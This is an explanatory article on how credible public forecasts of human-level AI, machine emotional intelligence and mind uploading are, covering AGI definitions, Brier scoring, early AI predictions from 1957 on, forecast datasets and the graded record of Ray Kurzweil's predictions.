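# Public claims of near-term human-level AI, emotional intelligence and mind uploading, and how credible they are

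## What is being claimed, and how a dated forecast is scored

For about seventy years, scientists, inventors and company heads have predicted when machines would match the human mind, understand human feelings or hold a copy of a particular person. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, said in October 2026 that human-level AI could arrive in 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). In 2014 the Japanese telecoms company SoftBank unveiled Pepper, a child-sized robot, and advertised it as the first personal robot that reads emotions. In 2005 Ian Pearson, the in-house futurologist at the British phone company BT, told *The Observer* that people should be able to download their minds into a machine by 2050.

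Hassabis makes a claim about what a machine can do, and Pearson about whether a person can be stored. SoftBank's slogan describes the skill of labeling a face correctly, but a listener can easily hear it as a promise of a machine with its own feelings. These questions need different evidence, and public claims often treat them as one.

### Human-level AI

Human-level AI means a machine that can do the general range of mental tasks that people do. The industry mostly calls it artificial general intelligence, or AGI, but has no agreed test for it, so forecasters use their own definitions. Hassabis defines it as a system that can do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) quotes this definition and objects that it leaves out physical tasks such as walking and wrongly treats human thinking as general.

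Applying two careful definitions of AGI to the same generation of models shows how much the choice of definition matters. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It divides the score equally among ten broad abilities from the psychology of intelligence testing, including reasoning, working memory and visual processing. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, scored 57%, compared with 27% for GPT-4 from 2023. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories. Because each ability counts for a tenth of the score, a system that gets zero for one of them can't score above 90%.

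About four months later, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argued in a *Nature* comment, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, that it does. They accumulate evidence in tiers, roughly as one would when judging a person, rather than looking for missing parts. As Erika Johnson of UC San Diego describes the tiers, the lowest requires basic literacy and adequate conversation, and the next requires olympiad gold medals and PhD-level problem solving in several fields. The top tier requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs, but few humans ever make one, so the argument doesn't depend on AI reaching it. On this account, frontier language models already meet the lower two.

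So a model of GPT-5's generation is human-level by one published standard and a little over halfway there by another, even though the two groups can agree about everything the model does. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) tests one strong claim, that current systems are AGI because they beat a well-educated adult on many tasks, against five families of definition. The claim passed only under definitions that count task performance. It failed under those built on test batteries like Hendrycks's and those that measure how efficiently a system learns new skills. It could not be judged under the economic definitions without evidence of machines replacing workers. One person chose and scored the definitions, using evidence from 2024 and 2025, so this is a worked illustration and not an independent finding.

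Speakers often don't define what they are claiming. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker NVIDIA, declared that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said he personally thought "we're there". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither specified a definition, a test or a threshold. In November Elon Musk announced the arrival of superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, after an Anthropic mathematician presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis written with the AI model Claude. Musk didn't identify the model he meant, according to El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026). The AI researcher Yann LeCun replied that no car can yet drive itself in all conditions, a skill most teenagers pick up in about 20 hours, according to NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate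 Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026). LeCun's example can be checked, but driving is a physical task, and Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately leave motor skills out of their definition. The example therefore can't settle the dispute unless both men first agree on whether motor skills count.

### Emotional intelligence

The psychologists Peter Salovey and John Mayer introduced emotional intelligence as a scientific term in 1990, and in 1997 they set out the version psychologists now call the ability model, which consists of four abilities. Perceiving emotion is noticing, for example, that a colleague's flat voice doesn't match the words "I'm fine." Using emotion is letting a feeling help one's thinking, as when mild unease makes a person read a contract twice. Understanding emotion is knowing where feelings come from and what they turn into, for instance that hurt over an insult can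 become resentment if it isn't dealt with. Managing emotion is calming oneself down or helping someone else to.

The model treats these as abilities that a test can measure, because some answers are better than others. Perceiving and understanding emotions carry over to machines fairly easily, but using and managing one's own feelings requires having them. A chatbot that picks the right answer on a questionnaire about using or managing feelings has shown only that it knows what a sensible person would do.

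Claims about emotional intelligence are clearer when they separate recognising an emotion, responding well to it, and feeling it. Emotion recognition software does only the first, by assigning an emotion label to a face, a voice or a body signal. It can do that accurately and still handle a grieving customer badly. A chatbot can write a consoling reply that a grieving person finds better than a friend's, but whether the chatbot feels anything remains an open question.

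Whether a machine understands or feels anything may remain an open question however good its behaviour gets. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined himself in a locked room, following written instructions for handling Chinese symbols so well that people outside think he speaks Chinese, though he understands none of it. He argued that a computer running a program is in the same position. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) note in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* that this argument puts no limit on what a machine can do, since Searle accepts that a machine could show every human behaviour and still understand nothing. They also note that it persuades only people who share his intuitions, and many philosophers don't. Who is right hardly matters for scoring forecasts. As long as no behaviour would settle the dispute, there is no agreed way to score "machines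 will have feelings by 2040" as true or false.

The forecast "People will believe that machines have feelings" is about people rather than machines. Armstrong and colleagues take it from a fictional dialogue in a 1999 book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. They consider it solid because people have read feelings into trees and storms and took even early chatbots to be sentient.

### Mind uploading

Mind uploading is the proposed transfer or copying of a person's mind into a computer. The route scientists discuss most is whole brain emulation, which would use a scan of a particular brain to build and run a computer model that reproduces its workings closely enough to behave as that brain would. A connectome, a map of the brain's neurons and their connections, would be one ingredient, but it would not reproduce the brain's activity by itself.

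A digital twin of a person is a chatbot or avatar built from their letters, recordings and data, without a brain scan. It imitates the person's behavior, whereas an emulation is meant to copy the brain processes that produced that behavior. A twin might fool the person's family but have no information about a childhood memory the person never shared. An emulation might have every connection in the right place and still produce only noise, because the scan missed an important chemical detail.

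Even if an emulation worked, it seems that no measurement of its behaviour could show whether it was the same person or a stranger with that person's memories. The same difficulty arises in judging whether a system has feelings. A forecaster can be held to a date for a working emulation, but it is harder to set a date for the person's survival.

### What makes a forecast checkable

A checkable forecast states an outcome, a deadline, a probability and a resolution criterion, which is the condition that decides whether the forecast came true. Few public claims include all four. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, came close in November 2026 when he raised his probability of AGI by 2028 from 50% to 65%, as the business magazine Inc. Russia reported. But "by 2028" can mean the first day of that year or the last, and unless everyone agrees on a definition of AGI beforehand, the forecast could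 be true under one of Hendrycks's and Chen's standards and false under the other.

In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) accept Kurzweil's forecast that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029 as checkable as it stands, but a stricter standard would require more detail.

In a Turing test, judges converse with a hidden human and a hidden machine and try to tell which is which. The forecast's wording leaves too much open because it doesn't specify who the judges are or how long the test lasts.

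Even a numerical test needs fixed conditions. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark that puts a system in unfamiliar environments without instructions, so it has to work out the goal. AGI Society reports that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 62.7% with the standard software for connecting models to the test and 99.9% with an adapter that preserves the model's reasoning between requests. A forecast of "90% on ARC-AGI-3" would therefore be right or wrong depending on which software was used.

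Vague wording also makes forecasts harder to score later. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations they thought very likely by 2000. *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (Muehlhauser, 2016) describes how a panel of eight experts later rated them. The experts agreed well on items like direct satellite broadcasts to homes, but poorly on items like "new techniques for keeping physically fit". Overall, the panel judged about 45% of the forecasts accurate.

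### The Brier score

Whether 45% is good depends on how sure the forecasters were, and a score has to take that into account. Glenn Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed one for the US Weather Bureau. In its modern form, take the probability given to each event, subtract 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, square the result, and average over all the events:

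Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (p − x)²

Zero is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. (Brier's own version also counts the error on the event not happening, so his figures come out twice as large.) Suppose ten events, of which three happen, and a forecaster who gives every one of them the same probability:

| Probability given each time | Penalty from the 3 that happen | Penalty from the 7 that don't | Brier score |
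|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3 × 0.01 = 0.03 | 7 × 0.81 = 5.67 | 0.57 |
| 50% | 3 × 0.25 = 0.75 | 7 × 0.25 = 1.75 | 0.25 |
| 30% | 3 × 0.49 = 1.47 | 7 × 0.09 = 0.63 | 0.21 |

The confident forecaster does far worse than someone who says 50% every time. Always giving the rate at which such events happen lowers the score to 0.21. To do better, a forecaster has to give higher probabilities to the events that happen than to those that don't. In Brier's table of ten rain forecasts, where it also rained three times, the forecaster varied the probabilities and scored about 0.10 on the modern scale.

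This rule discourages bluffing, because a forecaster who believes an event has probability q but announces p has an expected penalty of (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is smallest when p equals q. Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of their list. If that means roughly 90% confidence in each item, they score about 0.45. Muehlhauser considers a milder reading, in which "very likely" could mean as little as 65%. That gives 0.29, which is still worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by assigning 50% to every item.

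The score means little without many forecasts. If AGI doesn't arrive by Legg's deadline, his 65% forecast gets a penalty of 0.42, but a well-calibrated forecaster's 65% forecasts would also fail about a third of the time.

### When several things must all go right

Many claims in this field depend on a series of steps all succeeding. Suppose a forecast depends on five steps, each 80% likely given that the earlier ones have succeeded. The chance that all five succeed is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so the forecast is probably wrong even though each step is likely. For the whole forecast to be 80% likely, each step would have to be almost 96% likely.

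The calculation can also give too low a probability. It holds only if every step is necessary, and a second route to the same goal raises the overall probability. Each step's probability must also be estimated on the assumption that the earlier ones have succeeded, because a world that has solved the first four problems probably has more money and better tools for the fifth.

### Records that flatter the forecaster

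Forecasters tend to score their own predictions generously. Reviews that Kurzweil commissioned of his forecasts for 2009 rated 86% of them correct in one count and 94% in another, while volunteers recruited by Armstrong and colleagues rated 42% correct.

People misremember themselves as having been right, which is why Armstrong and colleagues insist on using the prediction as its author wrote it at the time. The public also remembers selectively. If twenty people each name a different year between 2027 and 2046, and human-level AI arrives in that span, one of them will be exactly right without any skill, and that person will get the attention. Selective memory can make a whole field look more foolish than it was. In a survey that the AI researcher Donald Michie published in 1973, the most common answer on when computers would reach adult human intelligence was "More than 50 years", as the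 research institute MIRI points out, but people mostly quote the bolder forecasts of that era.

Some forecast deadlines also move as time passes. Armstrong and Sotala collected 95 dated forecasts of human-level AI, going back to the 1950s, and found a cluster 15 to 25 years after the year they were made. Forecasts that had already failed showed the same pattern. A date twenty years away is close enough to excite people, but few will come back to check it. Their better-known result, that experts did no better than amateurs, doesn't stand, because Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced it to a misread spreadsheet column. The clustering was weaker in Armstrong's recount, where 36% of all forecasts, and 54% of forecasts by researchers working specifically on AGI, fell 10 to 25 years ahead.

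Forecast dates can also move closer. In December 2025 Hassabis put AGI five to ten years away, by May 2026 he was suggesting around 2030, and in October he said 2028 or 2029. Forecasters should change their minds as evidence comes in. But the October forecast would be right if AGI arrived in 2029, and the December one if it arrived in 2034, so a fair record has to score every forecast, not just the one people later choose to remember.

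## Forecasts of human-level machines from 1957 to 2012

On 14 November 1957 Herbert Simon gave the banquet address at a meeting of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh. He had written it with Allen Newell, with whom he had recently built one of the first artificial intelligence programs. The printed version, Simon and Newell's *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958), contains four predictions for the next ten years. It also makes the much larger claim that "in a visible future" machines would handle the same range of problems as the human mind. That claim can't be scored because it has no date. None of the four predictions had clearly come true by late 1967, when they fell due.

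### The four predictions of 1957

Simon and Newell predicted that a computer would be the world's chess champion, unless the rules barred it from competing. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in a six-game match in 1997 (Conversable Economist, *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived*, 2020). Deep Blue never held the title, but the exception about the rules covers that, so it is fair to say the prediction came true in 1997, about thirty years late.

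They also predicted that a computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem. When this came true depends on how much of the work the computer has to do. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to check the many cases in their proof of the four-colour theorem, but they had devised the proof themselves. In 1996 a program by William McCune at Argonne National Laboratory proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem that had been unsolved since the 1930s. This is probably the earliest good candidate, and it came 29 years late. But a mathematician had posed the problem, and "discover" seems to mean that the program must find the statement as well as the proof. If the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that a mathematician wrote with Claude in 2026 holds up, the theorem is clearly important enough, but Bernhard Riemann stated it in 1859.

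The prediction about music was that critics would accept a computer's compositions as having considerable aesthetic value. Simon told his audience that the ILLIAC computer at the University of Illinois was already composing, and that a competent judge found the results interesting. In 1997 an audience at the University of Oregon took a piece by David Cope's program EMI for real Bach, but they weren't a panel of critics, and mistaking a piece for Bach isn't quite the same as judging it to have aesthetic value. It's also unclear which critics, or how many, would have to accept the music, so there is no clear year, if any, in which the prediction came true.

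The last prediction was that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of "qualitative statements about the characteristics of computer programs", as Gigerenzer and Goldstein quote it. Taken literally, it hasn't come true, because most theories in the field are still verbal or statistical, though many psychologists now build computer models. Someone could call it half right if they counted every theory that describes memory as storage and retrieval among the statements about programs.

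When the computer scientist William Rapaport asked Simon for a citation in 1998, Simon replied that the four predictions were "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and that he would make them again (Rapaport and Simon 1998, an email exchange). Every prediction included a deadline, but if that is ignored, he had a case, at least for chess. Simon and Newell gave no probabilities, but a forecaster who had put 90% on each of the four would have a Brier score of 0.81, far worse than the 0.25 for putting 50% on each.

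Some contemporaries were unimpressed. The mathematician Richard Bellman wrote to the journal in 1958. His *Letter to the Editor—On “Heuristic Problem Solving,” by Simon and Newell* opens with the advice "Never make negative predictions" for anyone who wants to be honoured as a prophet in their own time.

### Simon in 1965 and Minsky in 1970

In *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965), Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be capable of doing any work a man can do. The forecast failed because no machine in 1985 could clean a hotel room, drive across a town or hold an ordinary conversation. In 2026, machines still can't do all the manual work that people can. Simon's forecast was about capability, so the fact that most people still had jobs in 1985 doesn't count against it.

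The shortest deadline of the period appeared in *Life* magazine, in an article about the wheeled robot Shakey. According to the journalist Darrach (1970), Marvin Minsky of MIT, another founder of the field, said that there would be "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years, or by 1978 at the latest. It would be able to read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics and tell a joke.

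Minsky later said that Darrach had misquoted him, a dispute Pamela McCorduck discusses in her history of the field, *Machines Who Think*, so it's fairer to judge him by what he published himself. In his 1967 textbook *Computation: Finite and Infinite Machines*, he expected the problem of creating artificial intelligence to be substantially solved within a generation. This forecast also failed, if a generation is 25 or 30 years, but it was far more cautious than the one in *Life*.

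### Why the early programs misled their makers

Simon and Newell gave an argument for their optimism, which Conversable Economist quotes at length, though they admitted that working examples were "still very few". They began by distinguishing two sorts of problem. A well-structured problem, such as scheduling a factory, can be put into numbers and solved by a known method. An ill-structured problem has a vague goal, involves words rather than numbers, or has no known method of solution. Their example was an executive drafting a sick-leave policy. People solve such problems with heuristics, rules of thumb that often help but don't guarantee a solution.

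With their colleague Cliff Shaw, they had written the Logic Theorist, a program that used heuristics to look for proofs in logic. It started from the theorem it had to prove and worked backwards, trying steps that looked promising instead of every possible step. It proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in a chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, Whitehead and Russell's treatise on the foundations of mathematics. Elsewhere, one program had learned to tell the letter O from the letter A, another designed small electric motors, and a third played checkers fairly well.

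They reasoned roughly that people need intuition to find proofs, and a program had found proofs, so intuition, insight and learning were no longer exclusive to humans. They thought any large, fast computer could have these abilities with the right program, and that computers would come to do the rest of what people do as the programs improved.

The weak step is the assumption that what is hard for people is also hard for machines. Few people can prove theorems, while almost everyone can walk through a cluttered room or follow a joke, but these common skills feel easy because people develop them through evolution and early childhood. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that it is easier to get a computer to play checkers like an adult than to give it the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. Theorem proving is among the tasks that suit machines, so a program's success at it is poor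 evidence that machines can do what people find easy.

The Logic Theorist showed that heuristics work when the goal is clear, but Simon and Newell extended this result to problems with unclear goals, despite having distinguished between the two. As they noted, finding a proof takes ingenuity, but checking one is mechanical. The program could therefore always determine whether it had succeeded. The executive with the sick-leave policy can't, because nobody has defined a good policy precisely enough.

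Success on small problems also didn't carry over to large ones. A chess player has about 35 legal moves in a typical position. Looking two moves ahead, one for each side, gives about 1,200 sequences, and looking six ahead gives about 1.8 billion. Heuristics reduce these numbers, but not nearly enough for the computers of 1967. Deep Blue needed to examine roughly 200 million positions a second to win.

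Armstrong and Sotala draw a distinction that helps explain this kind of mistake. Some goals need "grind", meaning money and labour spent on a known method, and people can forecast grind fairly well. Other goals need an insight that nobody has had yet, and mathematicians rarely try to predict when one will come. Simon and Newell forecast as if the necessary insights already existed. Anyone who argues that AI will arrive when computers reach the speed of the brain makes the same assumption, and Armstrong and Sotala found that people who argue this often don't defend it.

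The mistake would have been hard to spot at the time. In their later paper, Armstrong and colleagues compare the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop with the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's criticism of AI. The workshop's organisers expected about ten people to make significant progress on machine intelligence in one summer, while Dreyfus argued in the 1960s that the early successes wouldn't extend very far. The Dartmouth group had the expertise, and Dreyfus was an outsider who antagonised the people he criticised. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that the Dartmouth forecast should have been more reliable by every reasonable measure, but Dreyfus turned out to be much closer. However, Dreyfus had also written dismissively about chess programs, and he lost a game to one in 1967.

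### Ninety-five dated forecasts

Armstrong and Sotala's larger collection matters because a handful of famous quotations can't show how forecasters did in general. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter searched the literature on behalf of the Singularity Institute (now MIRI) and gathered 257 predictions about AI, the earliest made by Alan Turing in 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI.

Armstrong reduced each of the 95 forecasts to a single year. He used the midpoint of a range, or the year to which a forecaster gave a 50% probability. Some forecasters gave dates only for partial or superhuman AI, and he used those dates unchanged. He had to judge whether phrases like "within thirty years" meant a range or an end date.

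The predicted dates vary widely, often by fifty years or more. Armstrong and Sotala found a moderate cluster, with 34 of the 95 forecasts (36%) giving a date 16 to 25 years after the forecast was made. Forecasts that had already failed show a similar cluster, but this is weaker evidence of a shared bias than it seems. There are only 15 of them, and a forecast could have failed by 2012 only if its date fell before 2012, which excludes nearly all the distant dates.

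Armstrong and Sotala based their discredited finding about experts on a spreadsheet column that recorded how each forecaster had arrived at a date. One of the column's eight possible entries was "expert authority", which their analysis treated as meaning that the forecaster was an expert. Grace noticed that 62 forecasts carried this label, exactly the number of experts in the paper. The *Life* journalist Darrach was therefore classed as an expert, while Kurzweil and Moravec each appear as both experts and non-experts because they gave reasons for some forecasts but not others.

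Sotala accepted the correction but argued that experts still look like poor forecasters of AI. They contradict each other, and many of the dates they predicted have passed without human-level AI. Psychologists have also found that people become good at a judgement only when they get feedback on it, and forecasters of human-level AI get almost none. These are decent reasons to doubt that anyone can predict the year, but they don't show that AI researchers forecast no better than novelists.

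Grace's group, AI Impacts, had also cleaned the data, cutting it from 95 entries to 65, as its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes. The group removed duplicates, repeat forecasts by the same person within ten years, entries that weren't about general AI, and some that the compilers seemed to have collected in a biased way. It also removed survey results that the original dataset had counted as single forecasts. Michie's 1973 survey was apparently one of these, though it covered about ten times as many people as the known public forecasts from before 1980. After these changes, the median date on Armstrong's coding was still 2030.

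AI Impacts then sorted the forecasters by occupation, and Armstrong recounted how far ahead each group's dates lay. The differences are large:

| Group | Forecasts made since 2000 | Median date of those forecasts | Share of all the group's forecasts 10–25 years ahead | Share more than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 13 | 2033 | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 16 | 2051 | 27% | 23% |
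| Futurists | 6 | 2030 | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 6 | 2101 | 13% | 50% |

The groups are tiny (54% of the AGI researchers is seven people), so the exact figures mean little. But the order makes sense, because people who believe that AGI is close are more likely to work on it. Their optimism may have led them to the field rather than come from what they learned there. AI Impacts' *AI Timelines* concludes that this selection probably makes experts' dates too early, possibly by decades.

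People who expect AI soon are also more likely to make public forecasts, since someone who expects it in 2090 has little reason to announce it. Surveys include both groups. AI Impacts compared public forecasts with surveys of similar people and found that about half the surveys gave later dates, while the others roughly matched. The typical gap was about ten years.

The dataset gives some support to the story that AI's pioneers were unusually optimistic. All six forecasts from before 1980 had horizons shorter than 30 years, the median for the whole dataset. If each had an even chance of falling on either side of the median, the chance of all six falling below it would be 0.5⁶, or about 1.6%. But six forecasts is a small sample, and AI Impacts picked them out after looking at the data. From 1980 on, the typical horizon hardly changed, and forecasts made before and after 2000 look much alike.

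### The Maes–Garreau law

A popular explanation for over-optimistic dates is that forecasters hope to live to see the event. Pattie Maes, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, suggested this in a 1993 talk called "Why Immortality Is a Dead Idea". She had noticed that some of her colleagues expected to download their minds into computers, and she collected all the public predictions of this she could find. She plotted each predicted date against the year the forecaster would turn seventy. According to her colleague Rodney Brooks, the two matched in every case.

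Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, turned this into a law in his 2007 essay *The Maes-Garreau Point*. He added the name of the journalist Joel Garreau, who had noticed a similar hope. Kelly's law is that favourable predictions about future technology mostly fall within the forecaster's lifetime. Nobody could check the original finding by then, because Maes hadn't written up her talk or kept the data. Kelly did his own count of predictions of the Singularity, the moment when superhuman AI arrives. Half gave dates within the forecaster's lifetime, assuming everyone lives to 100.

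That is weak support, and wishful thinking isn't needed to explain it. A 40-year-old and a 50-year-old who both say "in 25 years" can both expect to be alive then, whether or not they care about dying. But Maes observed that the dates fell right at the end of each person's life. If forecasters chose dates that way, older people would give much shorter horizons, about twenty years for a 60-year-old compared with about fifty for a 30-year-old.

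In the larger dataset, forecasts don't cluster around the forecaster's expected death. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 forecasts, and only 12 of those (22%) fell within five years of the expected death. AI Impacts found almost no correlation (−0.017) between age and predicted time to AI. The data don't support Kelly's looser version either, that forecasters expect human-level AI within their own lifetimes. If each person is counted once and assumed to live to 80, fewer than half (19 of 46) made such a forecast.

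So the law fails for human-level AI, but this doesn't refute Maes. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* points out that she looked at uploading, which would directly save a person from death, while human-level AI would not. If hope biases forecasts, it should bias those about uploading most. Her observation could still be right for uploading, but her data is gone, so it remains an anecdote.

### What old misses are evidence of

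Muehlhauser (2016), in a study of past AI forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, describes a common argument that today's excitement about AI is probably hype because people have over-hyped AI repeatedly. The argument has some force, but less than it seems. Until human-level AI arrives, every forecast whose date has passed must be a miss, whether human-level AI is two years away or two hundred, so the misses alone can't show how far away it is.

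The early failed forecasts count most against later ones that use the same method. Simon and Newell extrapolated from a few impressive programs to the whole of human thought, and were wrong by decades. Someone who argues today that a model with an olympiad gold medal in mathematics will soon do everything else is making the same inference, and deserves the same doubt. The failures of 1967 count much less against a forecast based on measuring machines across many tasks, including ones that people find easy, though that forecast may still be wrong for other reasons.

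Old forecasts can also be checked for overconfidence. Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* describes a count of non-fiction predictions that three science fiction writers made about events at least thirty years ahead. Excluding ambiguous predictions, Arthur C. Clarke got 47% right, Isaac Asimov 44% and Robert Heinlein 32%. Karnofsky thinks people often get 40 to 50% of their interesting predictions right but state them with far too much certainty. He has a stake in the question because he argues that advanced AI may make this the most important century in history. Hit rates also depend heavily on how hard the predictions were. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019) is more pessimistic about learning from such exercises, partly because so many old forecasts are too vague to judge.

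Still, the split between accuracy and confidence seems right for AI. A reader in 1957 could reasonably have taken the chess prediction as a sign that computers would one day win, and ignored the ten-year deadline. A reader today might likewise keep the direction of a forecast and widen its dates, but the wider range has to include earlier dates as well as later ones. The AGI researchers' dates in the AI Impacts data looked decades too early to the people who analysed them, but their median was 2033, which is still seven years away.

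## Ray Kurzweil's forecast for 2029 and his record

Since 1999, Ray Kurzweil has predicted that AI will reach human level in 2029. That date is four years earlier than the median forecast from AGI researchers in the AI Impacts data. Kurzweil is an inventor who built a reading machine for the blind and sold speech recognition software, and he joined Google in 2012. He has published well over a hundred other dated predictions, and many of those dates have passed, so people can check his record, which they can't do for most AI forecasters.

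### The date since 1999

The forecast appeared in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), which describes life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. In the book's 2029, computers routinely pass what look like valid Turing tests, though people still argue about whether machines equal humans in every respect. *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) kept 2029 for the Turing test and put the Singularity in 2045, and *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) kept both dates. Kurzweil has also bet money on the 2029 date against the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor.

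Kurzweil has kept the date of 2029, but his prediction for that year has varied. In *Can we reverse-engineer the brain?*, O'Keefe (2013) asked him how long it would take to build a functioning artificial brain, and he replied that he had consistently said 2029. By 2024 he was giving that date for AGI. A chatbot could pass a Turing test without being an artificial brain or doing most human work, so one version of the forecast could be true by the end of 2029 and the others false.

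In the 2013 interview Kurzweil said that computers would already be superior to people if intelligence were only logical thinking. This overstated the ability of computers at the time, which calculated very well but couldn't reliably follow an argument written in English. He thought people were still ahead in emotional intelligence, which he described as "Being funny, being sexy, expressing love in a convincing way". He expected machines to catch up here too. In 2014 he again gave them about fifteen years to become convincing companions, which is a forecast about how well they would respond, not whether they would have feelings.

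### From a price curve to a human-level machine

Kurzweil bases his argument for 2029 on what he calls the law of accelerating returns. The argument starts with the number of calculations per second that a dollar buys, which Kurzweil (2010), in *How My Predictions Are Faring*, tracks from the 1890 US census, the first to use automatic tabulating machines, to 2008. On a graph where each step up the vertical axis multiplies the number by the same amount, steady exponential growth is a straight line. Kurzweil's line bends upwards, so he concludes that the doubling time is itself getting shorter, which he calls double exponential growth.

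He expects the curve to continue partly because engineers use the latest computers to design the next ones. He also argues that when one kind of hardware reaches its limits, as vacuum tubes did in the 1950s, researchers have a strong reason to develop a replacement, which then begins its own run of growth. He considers Moore's law, under which the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, only the fifth of these runs.

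To turn the curve into a date, he needs the speed of the brain. In the 1999 book he multiplies 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per connection per second, which gives 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. The date at which $1,000 buys that much is:

date = starting year + doubling time × log₂(brain speed ÷ speed $1,000 buys in the starting year)

If $1,000 bought a billion calculations per second in 1999, the brain was 20 million times faster, a gap of about 24 doublings. Doubling every 18 months would close the gap in 2035, and doubling every year would close it in 2023. Kurzweil's date of about 2019 requires an average doubling time of ten months. Errors in the estimate of the brain's speed change the date fairly little. If the true figure is ten times higher, the date is only about three doublings later.

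He allows roughly another ten years for the software, which he expects to come from reverse-engineering the brain. In 2010 he wrote that the resolution of brain scans and the amount of brain data were doubling every year, so researchers should soon be able to see how the brain works and copy it. He told O'Keefe that the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, consists of about 300 million copies of a module of roughly 100 neurons, all running the same algorithm. If so, researchers have only one algorithm to find, though he acknowledged that this contradicts an assumption made in much of neuroscience.

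The hardware data don't support this last step. A curve of calculations per dollar can show when a machine will be fast enough, but not when anyone will know what program to run on it. The curve for brain scanning tracks how much data researchers collect and doesn't measure how much they understand. Finding even a single algorithm could take five years or fifty. In Armstrong and Sotala's terms, Kurzweil forecasts the grind but assumes the insight will come on schedule.

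The hardware was late as well. Kurzweil had predicted that a top supercomputer would reach 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second by 2009, and IBM's Sequoia reached about that speed in 2012. The $1,000 computer fell much further behind. NVIDIA's RTX 2080 Ti graphics card, which went on sale in 2018 for about $1,000, did roughly 13 trillion ordinary calculations per second, about 1,500 times too few. Even at the lower precision that AI programs can use, it was almost 200 times too slow. Growth from a billion calculations per second in 1999 to 13 trillion in 2018 is about 14 doublings, or one every 16 or 17 months. That is very fast, but his forecast needed a doubling every ten months.

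Companies built programs that converse well by training language models on huge amounts of text, not by scanning brains as Kurzweil expected. He can fairly reply that cheap computing made this training possible. But if his forecast comes true this way, it will be partly by luck, because he allowed ten years for software developed by a different method.

### His grades and other people's

In 2010 Kurzweil reviewed the predictions for 2009 in his 1999 book. Of the 147 he counted, he graded 115 entirely correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partly correct and 3 wrong. The first two groups make up 86% of the total. He still quoted that figure in an interview with Fortune (2017), and when asked for a prediction that had failed, he named self-driving cars by 2009.

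Earlier in 2010, he had counted only 108 predictions for 2009 in the same book and considered 102 of them correct or essentially correct, according to science journalist John Rennie's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* in IEEE Spectrum.

Armstrong's *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013) divided the same material into 172 statements. Nine volunteers graded them as true, weakly true, impossible to decide, weakly false or false, though only one graded all of them. Their grades were split roughly evenly between true and false. A separate group, recruited through the volunteering site Youtopia, graded much more harshly.

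Armstrong repeated the exercise for 2019 with 34 assessors and 105 statements. The instructions in *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019* were to judge only accuracy and ignore how trivial a statement was. According to Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?*, the assessors rated 12% true, 12% weakly true, 10% undecidable, 15% weakly false and 52% false.

The lowest score comes from a strict grading of Wikipedia's list of Kurzweil's predictions. Peter Diamandis, who founded Singularity University with Kurzweil, had cited the list in support of the 86% figure. The grader read each item as written and counted near misses as misses. Of the 59 items he could rate, he found 4 correct. Counting three arguable items as correct would raise the score to 7 of 62, or 11%.

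| Who graded | Predictions | Right or nearly right | Wrong or mostly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, early 2010 | 108 for 2009 | 94% | 3% |
| Kurzweil, October 2010 | 147 for 2009 | 86% | 2% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 172 for 2009 | 42% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 172 for 2009 | 30% | 57% |
| Armstrong's 34 assessors | 105 for 2019 | 24% | 67% |
| One strict grader | 59 from Wikipedia, various years | 7% | 93% |

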